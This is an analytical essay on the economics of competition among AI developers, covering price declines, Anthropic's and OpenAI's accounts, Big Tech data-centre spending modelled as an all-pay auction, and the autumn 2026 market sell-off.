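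Two commentators draw opposite conclusions from Epoch AI's price data. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that large profits are hard to imagine when any advantage is short-lived and customers have no reason to stay. Tabarrok thinks open models are less of a threat than they look, because the leading labs keep getting cheaper too. He is probably right that open models will not win the whole market by being cheaper. But if every lab's prices fall at the same rate, customers may still get the savings.

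### Can a model be more than a commodity?

Narayanan and Kapur argue that competition will push the price of AI models down to cost, as it does with other commodities. They think the market meets the conditions for this unusually well. At least three labs make models of similar quality at similar cost, public tests let customers compare them, and open models make collusion on price very difficult.

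Narayanan and Kapur also argue that, historically, the builders of expensive infrastructure have rarely kept the value it creates. Telecom companies increased their network capacity 186,000-fold in seven years before prices crashed and some $2 trillion in market value disappeared, and airlines typically keep 2–4% of revenue as profit. They calculate that AI companies with a 5% net margin would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year to recover an investment of $4–8 trillion in five years. That looks too high, because the calculation seems to count part of the investment twice. Net margin is normally measured after depreciation, which already deducts the cost of the data centres from revenue.

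They expect the squeeze once progress slows. thomaaaskirk makes the same connection, since slower progress gives cheap rivals more time to catch up.

Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to improve their finances by selling products that customers find hard to leave. An assistant that has stored a company's documents, past conversations and the steps of its routine work is much harder to replace than a model accessed through an API. ChatGPT already brings in most of OpenAI's revenue. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which works more like a colleague than a tool. A business that relied on such a product in every team might find it almost impossible to give up.

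This escape is far from certain. Established software companies such as Salesforce and SAP hold much of the data that would keep customers from switching. Microsoft and Google can add AI to programs that businesses already pay for, and large customers may insist on the right to move their data elsewhere. OpenAI's attempt at an app store for customized chatbots failed. In China, Zhipu kept a 59% margin on installed systems after API prices collapsed, which somewhat supports the argument, but the company still lost a lot of money.

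If customers become hard to lure away, imitation by rivals should have less effect on both profits and the pace of development, because a lab could fall a few months behind without losing them.

### Did cheap imitation slow the leaders?

Imitation can reduce a lab's profits and still lead it to release models faster. Suppose an improved model earns $1 billion a month for four months, until imitators match it, and nothing afterwards. One new model a year then brings in $4 billion, and three bring in $12 billion. If each costs $3 billion to develop, the lab makes a profit of $1 billion a year with one model and $3 billion with three, so it releases three. Without imitation, a single model would have earned $12 billion over the year, and a second would only have replaced the first one's revenue. In this example, imitation cuts the yearly profit from $9 billion to $3 billion and triples the pace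 of development.

The effect reverses if each model costs $5 billion. Four months of income no longer cover the cost, so the lab loses money on every schedule and stops building models. Goettler and Gordon's model of the processor industry had a similar turning point, and innovation was fastest when copying was possible but weaker than they had estimated.

So far the leading labs have behaved as if new models were worth the cost. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the investors who sold Nvidia because of R1 were wrong about demand for chips. Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean faster development, but Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) also describes capabilities as accelerating on leading benchmarks during the year that began with R1.

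That is good evidence against a large slowdown but weak evidence that imitation made the labs hurry. Reasoning models drove much of the progress in 2025, and OpenAI introduced them before DeepSeek copied the idea. The leading labs were also racing one another and would presumably have kept spending without DeepSeek. The price war did more visible damage to the smaller Chinese developers, who had to find other things to sell.

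Training a frontier model has also become about 3.5 times more expensive each year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by the Hindustan Times. If the income from a few months' lead over imitators grows more slowly than that cost, labs will eventually have a reason to delay their next model.

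## Anthropic's accounts: what a leading developer earns

Judging whether competition has hurt the leading labs requires knowing their costs and sales as well as their prices, because profit depends on all three. Anthropic published these figures on 26 October 2026 in its prospectus (or S-1), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It was the first standalone American lab to publish its accounts. A week later it added its results for July to September.

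### Four measures of profit and loss

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, twelve times as much as the year before, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In those six months the company made $1.6 billion by one measure and lost $80.7 billion by another. The table, in billions of dollars, combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

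| | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | 7.3 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Operating result | −8.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | −4.9 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Net result | −42.0 | −80.7 | −23.3 |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research. The net result also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes.

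Most of the net loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may swap the loan for 1% of it. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company must record a $2 billion loss although it has paid nothing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts Anthropic's charge at $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. The charge grows when investors value Anthropic more highly, so it doesn't measure how competition has affected the business.

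The adjusted profit excludes shares paid to employees and non-cash donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A lab that could not offer shares would have to pay its researchers more cash, so excluding the shares makes the business look more profitable than it is. The excluded items came to $2.3 billion in the first half, more than the adjusted profit itself. Without the adjustment, Anthropic has made an operating profit in only one quarter, April to June 2026, when it earned $974 million.

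An auditor must check the annual accounts in an American prospectus but not the results for part of a year. The figures for 2025 are therefore more reliable than those for 2026, which are probably unaudited.

The cash figures are more favourable. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. By the end of September, the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

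### Gross margin and the cost of computing

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. In 2024 Anthropic's was minus 94%, so it spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar it took from paying customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported that the company hoped to reach 77% by 2028. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*, citing people familiar with a presentation to investors, puts the margin at 85% for the third quarter of 2026, already above the 2028 target.

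The same people put Anthropic's margin after all its computing costs at just over 40%. The gap between the two margins gives a rough idea of what the company spends on future models. If serving customers took 15% of third-quarter revenue, it cost about $2.5 billion. The full computing bill was $9.9 billion, so the other $7.3 billion presumably went mostly to research and training. Free users and Anthropic's own use of Claude would account for some of it, and companies do not all define gross margin the same way.

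Anthropic's computing costs fell from over 250% of quarterly revenue to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58% in the third. The Tribune reports that the company had more demand than it could serve and bought $5 billion of capacity on short contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones. Its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. If that capacity had cost 15% less, the margin would have stayed at 19%, so expensive computing could explain the whole drop. Price cuts may also have contributed, but a company with more demand than it can serve loses less business to a cheaper rival than one with spare capacity.

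Some of Anthropic's revenue also goes to its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in the company or rent computers to it, and all three sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Hindustan Times reports that these sales made up 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Fees to partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, an increase that was again larger than the adjusted profit. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the three companies can see its prices and terms and could favour their own models.

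### Profit on a model and profit of the company

A lab can make money on every model it releases and still lose money every year. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion the following year, after the cost of serving customers. The model has made a profit of $1 billion, but if the lab spends $3 billion that year developing the next one, it reports a loss of $1 billion. If the next model then brings in $6 billion while its successor costs $9 billion, the annual loss grows to $3 billion, even though both released models brought in twice what they cost to develop.

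More generally, suppose each model sells for a year and brings in *r* times what it cost to develop, and each new model costs *g* times as much as the last. If the current model cost *C*, the lab's result for the year is:

*rC* − *gC* = (*r* − *g*)*C*

A model pays for itself if *r* is above 1, but the company makes a profit only if *r* is above *g*. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, each model would have to bring in 3.5 times its cost for the company to break even.

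Rivals can lower *r* by forcing prices down or by shortening the time before customers switch. They can also raise *g* by making each lab spend more on the next model. A lab that stopped developing models would immediately save *gC* and report a large profit, but that profit would last only until rivals' better models took its customers. A lab therefore has to keep paying for new models to earn much of the profit on its existing ones.

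Anthropic has probably earned back the cost of its models. With a gross margin of 85%, it had about $14.4 billion left after serving customers in the third quarter of 2026, more than its entire operating expenses for 2025, which were $12.65 billion. The models on sale that summer also drew on research done in 2026, but all of Anthropic's computing bills from January 2025 to June 2026 totaled only $16.3 billion. Even after fees to partners, a few such quarters would repay the cost of these models several times over. The company as a whole still made an operating loss that quarter because it spent so much on computing for other purposes.

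### OpenAI's losses in 2025

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) is based on its audited accounts for 2025, which Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The net loss was about $38.5 billion. As at Anthropic, most of the loss, about $30 billion, came from revaluing investors' rights.

The detailed costs, given here in billions of dollars, come from Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

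| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 |

OpenAI kept 43% of its revenue after the direct cost of sales in 2025, up from 28% in 2024. Its operating loss still more than doubled because it spent much more on research and on winning users. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models had earned back what they cost to develop, because the $5.6 billion left after the cost of sales in 2025 was less than the company spent on research in 2024. This comparison is rough, since some of that research never led to a product and some went into models that are still earning money.

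Some accounts put OpenAI's 2025 loss at only $8 billion. Exame's *Por que a OpenAI, do ChatGPT, perdeu US$ 39 bilhões* (2026) explains that this figure excludes employees' shares and computing credits from Microsoft. Without the credits, OpenAI would have had to buy that computing, so its operating loss of $20.9 billion is a better guide to what the race cost it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that it made sense to accept losses for a good while as long as the models kept improving.

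### OpenAI's two run rates

Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, at $11.5 billion against $6.7 billion. OpenAI's only public figures for later months are conflicting leaked run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a year. On 29 September, CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion. Ten days later, Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reported almost $50 billion for September.

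A source told Reuters that the higher number, $70 billion, came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and pays Amazon a fee averaging about $16. OpenAI leaves sales through such partners out of its run rate. On this account, the $70 billion would be an estimate of OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, and the $50 billion is OpenAI's own count.

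Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) describes a simpler mistake. Investors heard that revenue had grown by 70%, applied that to August's run rate of $40 billion and got about $70 billion. But according to CNA, the 70% growth began in early July. A run rate of $50 billion in September implies about $29 billion at the start of July, close to the second quarter's $6.7 billion, or $27 billion a year. The $50 billion figure is therefore safer. OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion only by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers.

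Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, scaled up in the same way, comes to $68 billion a year. OpenAI was evidently catching up, but a run rate does not include costs, and OpenAI has not published a profit or loss for 2026.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic depends on a few large customers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and the top five provided about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. Meta and Microsoft, both major customers, have been moving work to their own AI tools, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*.

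According to the same report, Anthropic told investors that 5–7% of its revenue had come from developers distilling Claude, or training their own models on its outputs. That would be roughly $2 billion over nine months, paid in part by companies trying to undercut Anthropic. Nolan describes the same 5–7% more broadly, as revenue from customers who Anthropic later found had broken its rules. Anthropic cut this business back in the third quarter, giving up income to make copying harder.

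Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from over 140% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, blames gains by OpenAI, a shortage of computing power and customers who moved to cheaper open-source models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that people disliked several of Anthropic's recent models and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra only came out in September, so it can't explain much of the slowdown. The other explanations are plausible, and they suggest that a lab can lose sales within months of falling even slightly behind. Losses like this keep contestants racing in the Tullock model.

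Existing customers were still spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than half of those spending at least $100,000 a year used both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its own applications, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The share was around 30% nine months earlier. This supports the prediction in *Up the Stack* that labs will try to escape price competition by building products that are hard to give up. But customers who buy more may still be able to leave, and Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* reports that Damodaran doubts they will stay.

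### Computing that Anthropic has already promised to buy

By November 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing and infrastructure. About half of the spending should fall before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered.

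Many of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging growth by one year could bankrupt the company. The contracts also mean that lower returns would slow development less. If a price war cut Anthropic's margins in 2028, the company would still have to pay for most of its computers, so leaving them idle would save little. Lower returns could discourage new orders, but capacity already on order would keep arriving for years. That would change only if Anthropic ran out of money or renegotiated, and a rival might then take over the machines.

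### What a value of $1.5 trillion assumes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and that this price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Share sales, including private ones to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, totalled more than $107 billion. The $1.5 trillion appears to include shares that employees and noteholders have yet to receive. Without them the value was nearer $1.1 trillion.

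Investors had lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value beforehand. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers thought the company was worth up to $2 trillion in early October, then $1.4–1.5 trillion after it briefed them on its finances. After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, they talked of $1.2–1.3 trillion, and some considered $1.1 trillion. Slower growth at Anthropic probably explains much of the first drop, but the second had more to do with the market as a whole. Even the lowest estimate was above the $965 billion at which private investors had valued the company in May.

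Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and fell nearly 9% on the second. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quotes an observer who attributed the volatility to "wildly different opinions" about the company's profitability.

A calculation shows why those opinions differ. If investors eventually value Anthropic at 25 times its annual profit, a value of $1,500 billion requires a profit of $60 billion a year. The revenue needed to produce that profit depends on the profit margin.

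| Profit margin | Revenue needed per year | Compared with the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $200 billion | 3 times |
| 10% | $600 billion | 9 times |
| 3% | $2,000 billion | 29 times |

Competition matters most here because it can lower the margin. The first row is close to what some investors expected, since Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* ties the valuation to revenue of that size within two years. At a 3% margin, like an airline's, Anthropic would need more sales than any company has ever had. Later profit also has to be bigger. An investor who wants 9.74% a year, the rate Damodaran uses, and receives no dividends needs about 2.5 times as much profit if it takes ten years to arrive.

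Damodaran himself expects margins of about 10% on cheap, often open-source models and close to 40% on the best ones. With three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue from the best models, its margin would be 32.5%, which he lowers to 27.5% to allow for regulation. If only a quarter came from the best models, the same method would give 17.5% before that allowance. Anthropic can therefore keep its high margin only if its models stay better than the cheap ones.

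He values the company at $1.475 trillion in his main scenario, in which revenue reaches $1 trillion in 2036. In his worst scenario, revenue reaches only $200 billion, margins fall towards those of the mass market and computing stays expensive. The company then has a negative value and does not survive. In his best scenario, it is worth $4.04 trillion. He later lowered his main estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, partly because of higher computing costs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*.

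### Has rivalry lowered returns so far?

Anthropic's margins rose sharply during two years of intense competition. Its costs per answer seem to have fallen faster than its prices, and demand grew faster than the company could buy computers. Without competitors, Anthropic would surely have charged more, so competition may still have cost it a lot of profit. But its accounts show no sign of a price war like the one that ruined margins on API sales in China.

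Rivalry most clearly raises costs through spending on future models. OpenAI's research spending and Anthropic's expensive short-term computing both reduced company profits, even though existing products had healthy margins. Rivalry is probably not the only reason for this spending, because a lab without competitors would still want better models to sell, but it would have less need to hurry or to pay extra for computers at short notice.

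Returns also seem very uneven. Anthropic had a profitable quarter, while the smaller Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax lost several times their revenue. If competition keeps hurting followers more than leaders, the reward for leading will grow even as average returns fall. However, the lead has been short-lived. OpenAI had higher revenue than Anthropic until the spring of 2026, and by the autumn OpenAI was again growing faster.

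## The spending race for data centres and researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from larger companies, several of which also develop models of their own. The four biggest spenders, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned more than $700 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. Investors have doubted for years that this spending will pay for itself, so the four budgets are a good place to look for signs that low expected returns slow the race.

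### Capital expenditure from 2024 to 2027

The table gives capital expenditure by calendar year, in billions of dollars. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' results, and those for 2026 are the plans they gave that October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 78 | 128 | 220 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 170 |
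| Total | 246 | 409 | 720–740 |

The companies count their spending slightly differently (Meta and Microsoft include some leased equipment), but it rose by two-thirds in 2025 and was on course to rise by nearly four-fifths in 2026.

None of the four had set a public budget for 2027 by the end of October, but all expected to spend heavily. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, promised to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Alphabet expected a significant increase, Meta (2026) planned to keep "investing aggressively", and Microsoft expected its spending to accelerate in the first half of the year. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cites analysts who forecast industry-wide capital expenditure of $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

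Much of this building serves customers who already pay. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google, and Microsoft still could not meet demand. But AI labs are among the largest of these customers. OpenAI alone accounted for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue that quarter (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). Some of the demand for new data centres therefore comes from the race itself and would shrink if the labs slowed down.

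Alphabet is even paying to develop a product that competes with its own search business. Growth in its search revenue fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the slowdown to users reading Google's AI summaries instead of clicking on links. Igami's disk-drive results implied that a company in this position has reasons both to hesitate and to hurry. Alphabet more than doubled its budget, so the reasons to hurry seem to have been stronger, although the growth of its cloud business would have justified some of the increase anyway.

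### Why executives would rather overspend

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that he saw more risk in building too slowly and being unprepared when superintelligence arrived.

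Both men are comparing a limited loss with a much larger one. Suppose extra data centres cost $200 billion. If superintelligence does not come soon, the company can recover half of that by using them for other work, so it loses $100 billion. If superintelligence comes soon, a company with the data centres ends up $1,000 billion better off than one without them, after paying for them. Building them is worthwhile if the chance of early superintelligence is more than about 9%.

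By this reasoning, an executive can become much more pessimistic without spending less. If the estimated chance falls from 40% to 15%, the executive spends the same amount, but if it falls to 5%, the executive cancels the whole project. Doubts about returns might therefore have little effect on spending for years and then suddenly reduce it.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the extra data centres would secure the company's place. If every rival reasons the same way and builds the same amount, they all pay and none moves ahead.

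Shareholders have less reason to accept the argument than executives do. An investor who owns shares in all four companies gains nothing when Meta takes a customer from Google, but pays for both companies' data centres. Such an investor is also hedged against one company losing its position to another, a risk that executives still face. Investors have mixed views, though, and CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes them as worried about both overspending and falling behind.

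At Meta, shareholders also have little power to object. The company plans to issue non-voting shares in January 2027, and its board said one reason was the scale of investment needed to compete. Buyers of these shares will help pay for any overspending while Zuckerberg keeps control.

### The all-pay auction

Economists model some contests as all-pay auctions, in which the highest bidder wins the prize and every bidder, including the losers, pays their own bid. An extra dollar can decide the outcome of an all-pay auction, whereas in a Tullock contest it slightly improves a company's chance of winning.

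Suppose Google and Meta are equally strong, want the same prize worth $1,000 billion, and each choose a budget without seeing the other's. Each needs to keep its budget unpredictable. If Google were certain to spend $400 billion, Meta would spend slightly more and win, so Google would want to raise its own budget. Once budgets approached $1,000 billion, the lower bidder would do better to drop out, and the other would then have spent far more than it needed to.

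The solution is for each company to pick its budget at random, with every amount from zero to *V* equally likely. A bid of *b* then beats the rival with probability *b*/*V*, and its expected profit is:

(*b* / *V*) × *V* − *b* = 0

Every bid up to *V* gives an expected profit of zero, so neither company can do better by bidding differently. Each spends *V*/2 on average. If the prize is $1,000 billion, the winner spends $667 billion on average and the loser $333 billion, which together equal the entire prize. Two rivals in the basic Tullock contest would together spend half of it.

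The result is worse if companies also lose by being out of position, as Zuckerberg fears. Suppose a company that does not win also loses *L*, whether or not it bid. Each company then bids (*V* + *L*)/2 on average and expects to lose *L*, the same amount it would lose by staying out.

Doubts about the value of the prize can reduce spending in this model, but the effect depends on which companies have them. If both companies decide that the prize is worth only $500 billion, they spend $500 billion in total instead of $1,000 billion. If only one does, total spending falls further, to $375 billion on average, because that company often bids nothing and its rival never needs to bid more than $500 billion. With three companies, as long as two still value the prize at $1,000 billion, those two spend $1,000 billion between them and the third bids nothing. One sceptical company would therefore do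 little to slow a race among several confident ones.

### Where the comparison fails

A company can resell a data centre or use it for something else, whereas a losing bid in an all-pay auction is worth nothing. Meta can move its computers between training models, choosing which advertisements to show and running new products. But AI chips go out of date quickly, which limits reuse. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-lived equipment, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

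Reuse reduces a single company's loss from overspending, but it does not necessarily improve returns for all of them. If each bidder in the example could recover half of whatever it spent, a dollar of spending would cost it 50 cents. Both would bid twice as much and still expect to earn nothing.

The race may also have several winners. 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most businesses using more than one. Amazon rents computers to competing labs and sells access to many companies' models, so it can earn money whichever of them leads. Its budget, the largest of the four, is therefore hard to explain as a bid for a prize that only one company can win. This suggests that less of the spending is wasted than the all-pay auction model implies.

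Jassy still argues that Amazon must invest to keep its lead in cloud computing. A company can take part in a spending race over data centres without expecting to build superintelligence first.

### Who collects the money

Somebody receives the money that competitors spend, although the contest models treat it as lost. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI models, made a net profit of $72.9 billion in its financial year to January 2025, or 56% of its $130.5 billion revenue.

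Makers of memory chips have also profited. At SK Hynix, a South Korean company that supplies memory for Nvidia's chips, operating profit rose from 35% of sales in 2024 to 49% in 2025. Power companies gain where electricity is scarce. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of thirteen American states, holds auctions that set what power plants are paid for promising to be available. In the July 2024 auction, the price rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. The grid's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the resulting bill, or nearly two-thirds, to data centres.

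Some of the companies in this race also supply their rivals. Google's cloud business rents computers to other AI developers and sells them Google's own chips. Its operating profit more than tripled in a year, to $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A supplier can therefore earn good returns from a rival lab even when the lab itself does not.

Suppliers have begun to help pay for their customers' purchases. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of new Meta shares, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). If Meta spends that money on their chips, they will in effect have traded chips for a stake in Meta. The sum is small compared with Meta's budget, but chipmakers are earning large profits and so have a reason to keep the race going.

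### Meta's offers to researchers

Researchers can also receive part of the returns. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, replied that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few people in senior roles had received offers that large. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years and doubled the offer after he turned it down. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's work on superintelligence.

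These sums look less strange beside the cost of computers. If Meta paid fifty researchers $250 million each over four years, it would spend about $3.1 billion a year on them, or 4% of its capital expenditure in 2025. They would be worth the money even if they made Meta's computers only slightly more productive.

A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta does not add to the number of researchers in the world. Meta gains at OpenAI's expense, and OpenAI may have to raise its remaining staff's pay to stop more people leaving. This is business stealing, and it could speed up or slow down development. A team that loses its best people slows down, but ideas spread faster and a trailing lab may catch up. In October 2026 Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. If the hiring helped, it added another close competitor, although Meta had also bought many more computers by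 then.

### More computers or more expensive ones

A bigger budget speeds up development only if it adds computing power. Suppose the labs together spend $30 billion on a million chips at $30,000 each, then double their budgets. If factories can make two million chips, the labs get twice the computing power. If factories can make only a million, the price rises to $60,000 and the labs get no more computing power than before. Each lab must still pay the higher price, because otherwise it would lose its chips to the others.

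The spending has added computing capacity, but some of it has probably gone on higher prices. Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year. Microsoft opened 24 data centres in the third quarter of 2026, and Meta was on course to nearly double its computing capacity over the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Plans USD 95 Billion Capital Raise* (2026). However, Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026) attributed the increase in Amazon's 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion to a shortage of memory chips. If so, some of the extra $20 billion probably went on higher prices. The payments to power plants in PJM also went largely to existing plants.

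When chip prices rise, AI developers can get more computing power even if factories make no more chips, because other buyers drop out. The Los Angeles Times' *AI stock selloffs fuel fears Big Tech’s best quarters are over* (2026) reports that the AI boom has pushed up chip prices and hurt demand for personal computers. ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт* reports that Microsoft's sales of Windows licences and devices fell by 22% in a year, which its chief executive, Satya Nadella, blamed on expensive memory. In this case, buyers of ordinary computers bear part of the cost of faster AI development. High profits should also lead chipmakers to build more factories, so a bidding war that adds little computing power now may add more in a few years.

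### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors' doubts turned into heavy selling in October 2026. Meta's shares fell by nearly 7% on 22 October, the day after it raised the lower end of its spending plan. A week later Alphabet's shares fell 12% in one day, after it reported slower advertising growth and a second quarter of negative free cash flow, meaning that it had invested more than its operations brought in. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology, lost more than $1 trillion in value, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. A poor forecast from Intel contributed to the fall, along with concern about spending.

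No company announced a cut because of these doubts. Meta raised the bottom of its spending range for 2026 from $130 billion to $135 billion. Alphabet and Amazon kept the plans they had raised in July. Microsoft lowered its plan from $175 billion to $170 billion, but only because some capacity it had arranged to rent arrived late, which pushed the spending into later months.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four companies gave these plans between 21 and 29 October, before the steepest falls. The plans do show that executives were willing to ignore months of earlier worry. Alphabet has promised details of its 2027 budget with its next results. Those details will be a better test.

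The sell-off matters more now that the companies need outside money. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from shares in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). On 26 October, four days after its own shares fell, Meta said it planned to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of a data centre project that Meta is building in Texas. SpaceX, which owns xAI, arranged a deal worth about $40 billion for an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo to buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX. Of these companies, only Microsoft still paid for its investment from its own cash flow.

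A lower share price does little to slow a rich company's spending. If Alphabet's shares fall by 12%, it has to sell about 14% more of them to raise the same amount. Existing commitments also make it harder to cut spending quickly. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta has committed to about $825 billion of future spending and Alphabet to $1.08 trillion. Anthropic's long contracts for computing also make quick cuts harder.

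The largest fall, on 5 November, had a different cause. Two days earlier, American voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit new data centres. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq was down 5.2% by midday. Investors, who in October had feared that companies would spend too much on data centres, now feared that companies would be unable to build them.

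Suppliers' shares fell most. Nvidia fell 8%, while AMD and the memory-chip maker Micron each fell about 14%. Meta fell only 3.4% and Microsoft 2.8%. If the big buyers are caught in a wasteful bidding war, a limit on all of them should hurt their suppliers more than the buyers, much as a limit on entry made disk-drive manufacturers richer in a simulation. The share prices fit that idea, but one day of panic selling cannot confirm it.

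Even after the vote, the analyst Dan Ives expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, with much slower growth into 2028. He estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would never go ahead. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that every large cloud company was now considering building abroad, which would move some of the spending without reducing it.

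Smaller companies have fewer ways to fund their spending. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres and rents them to AI developers, lost about 18% of its market value in two days. It has no other large business, such as a search engine or online shop, to cover its costs. If lenders lose confidence, companies like CoreWeave will probably have to cut spending long before Alphabet or Amazon does.

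## How developers react when a rival pulls ahead

A company's reaction to a rival's launch is easier to see in its release plans, which can change within days, than in its spending plans, because data centres take years to build. Google declared a "code red" in December 2022 and OpenAI did so in December 2025, each after a competitor's launch. Journalists saw internal memos in both cases, so it is possible to work out much of what the companies hurried and postponed.

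A company that feels behind can bring forward a release, cut back on testing or speed up its research. Only faster research directly changes the pace of development, and it is the hardest of the three to arrange quickly.

### Google after ChatGPT

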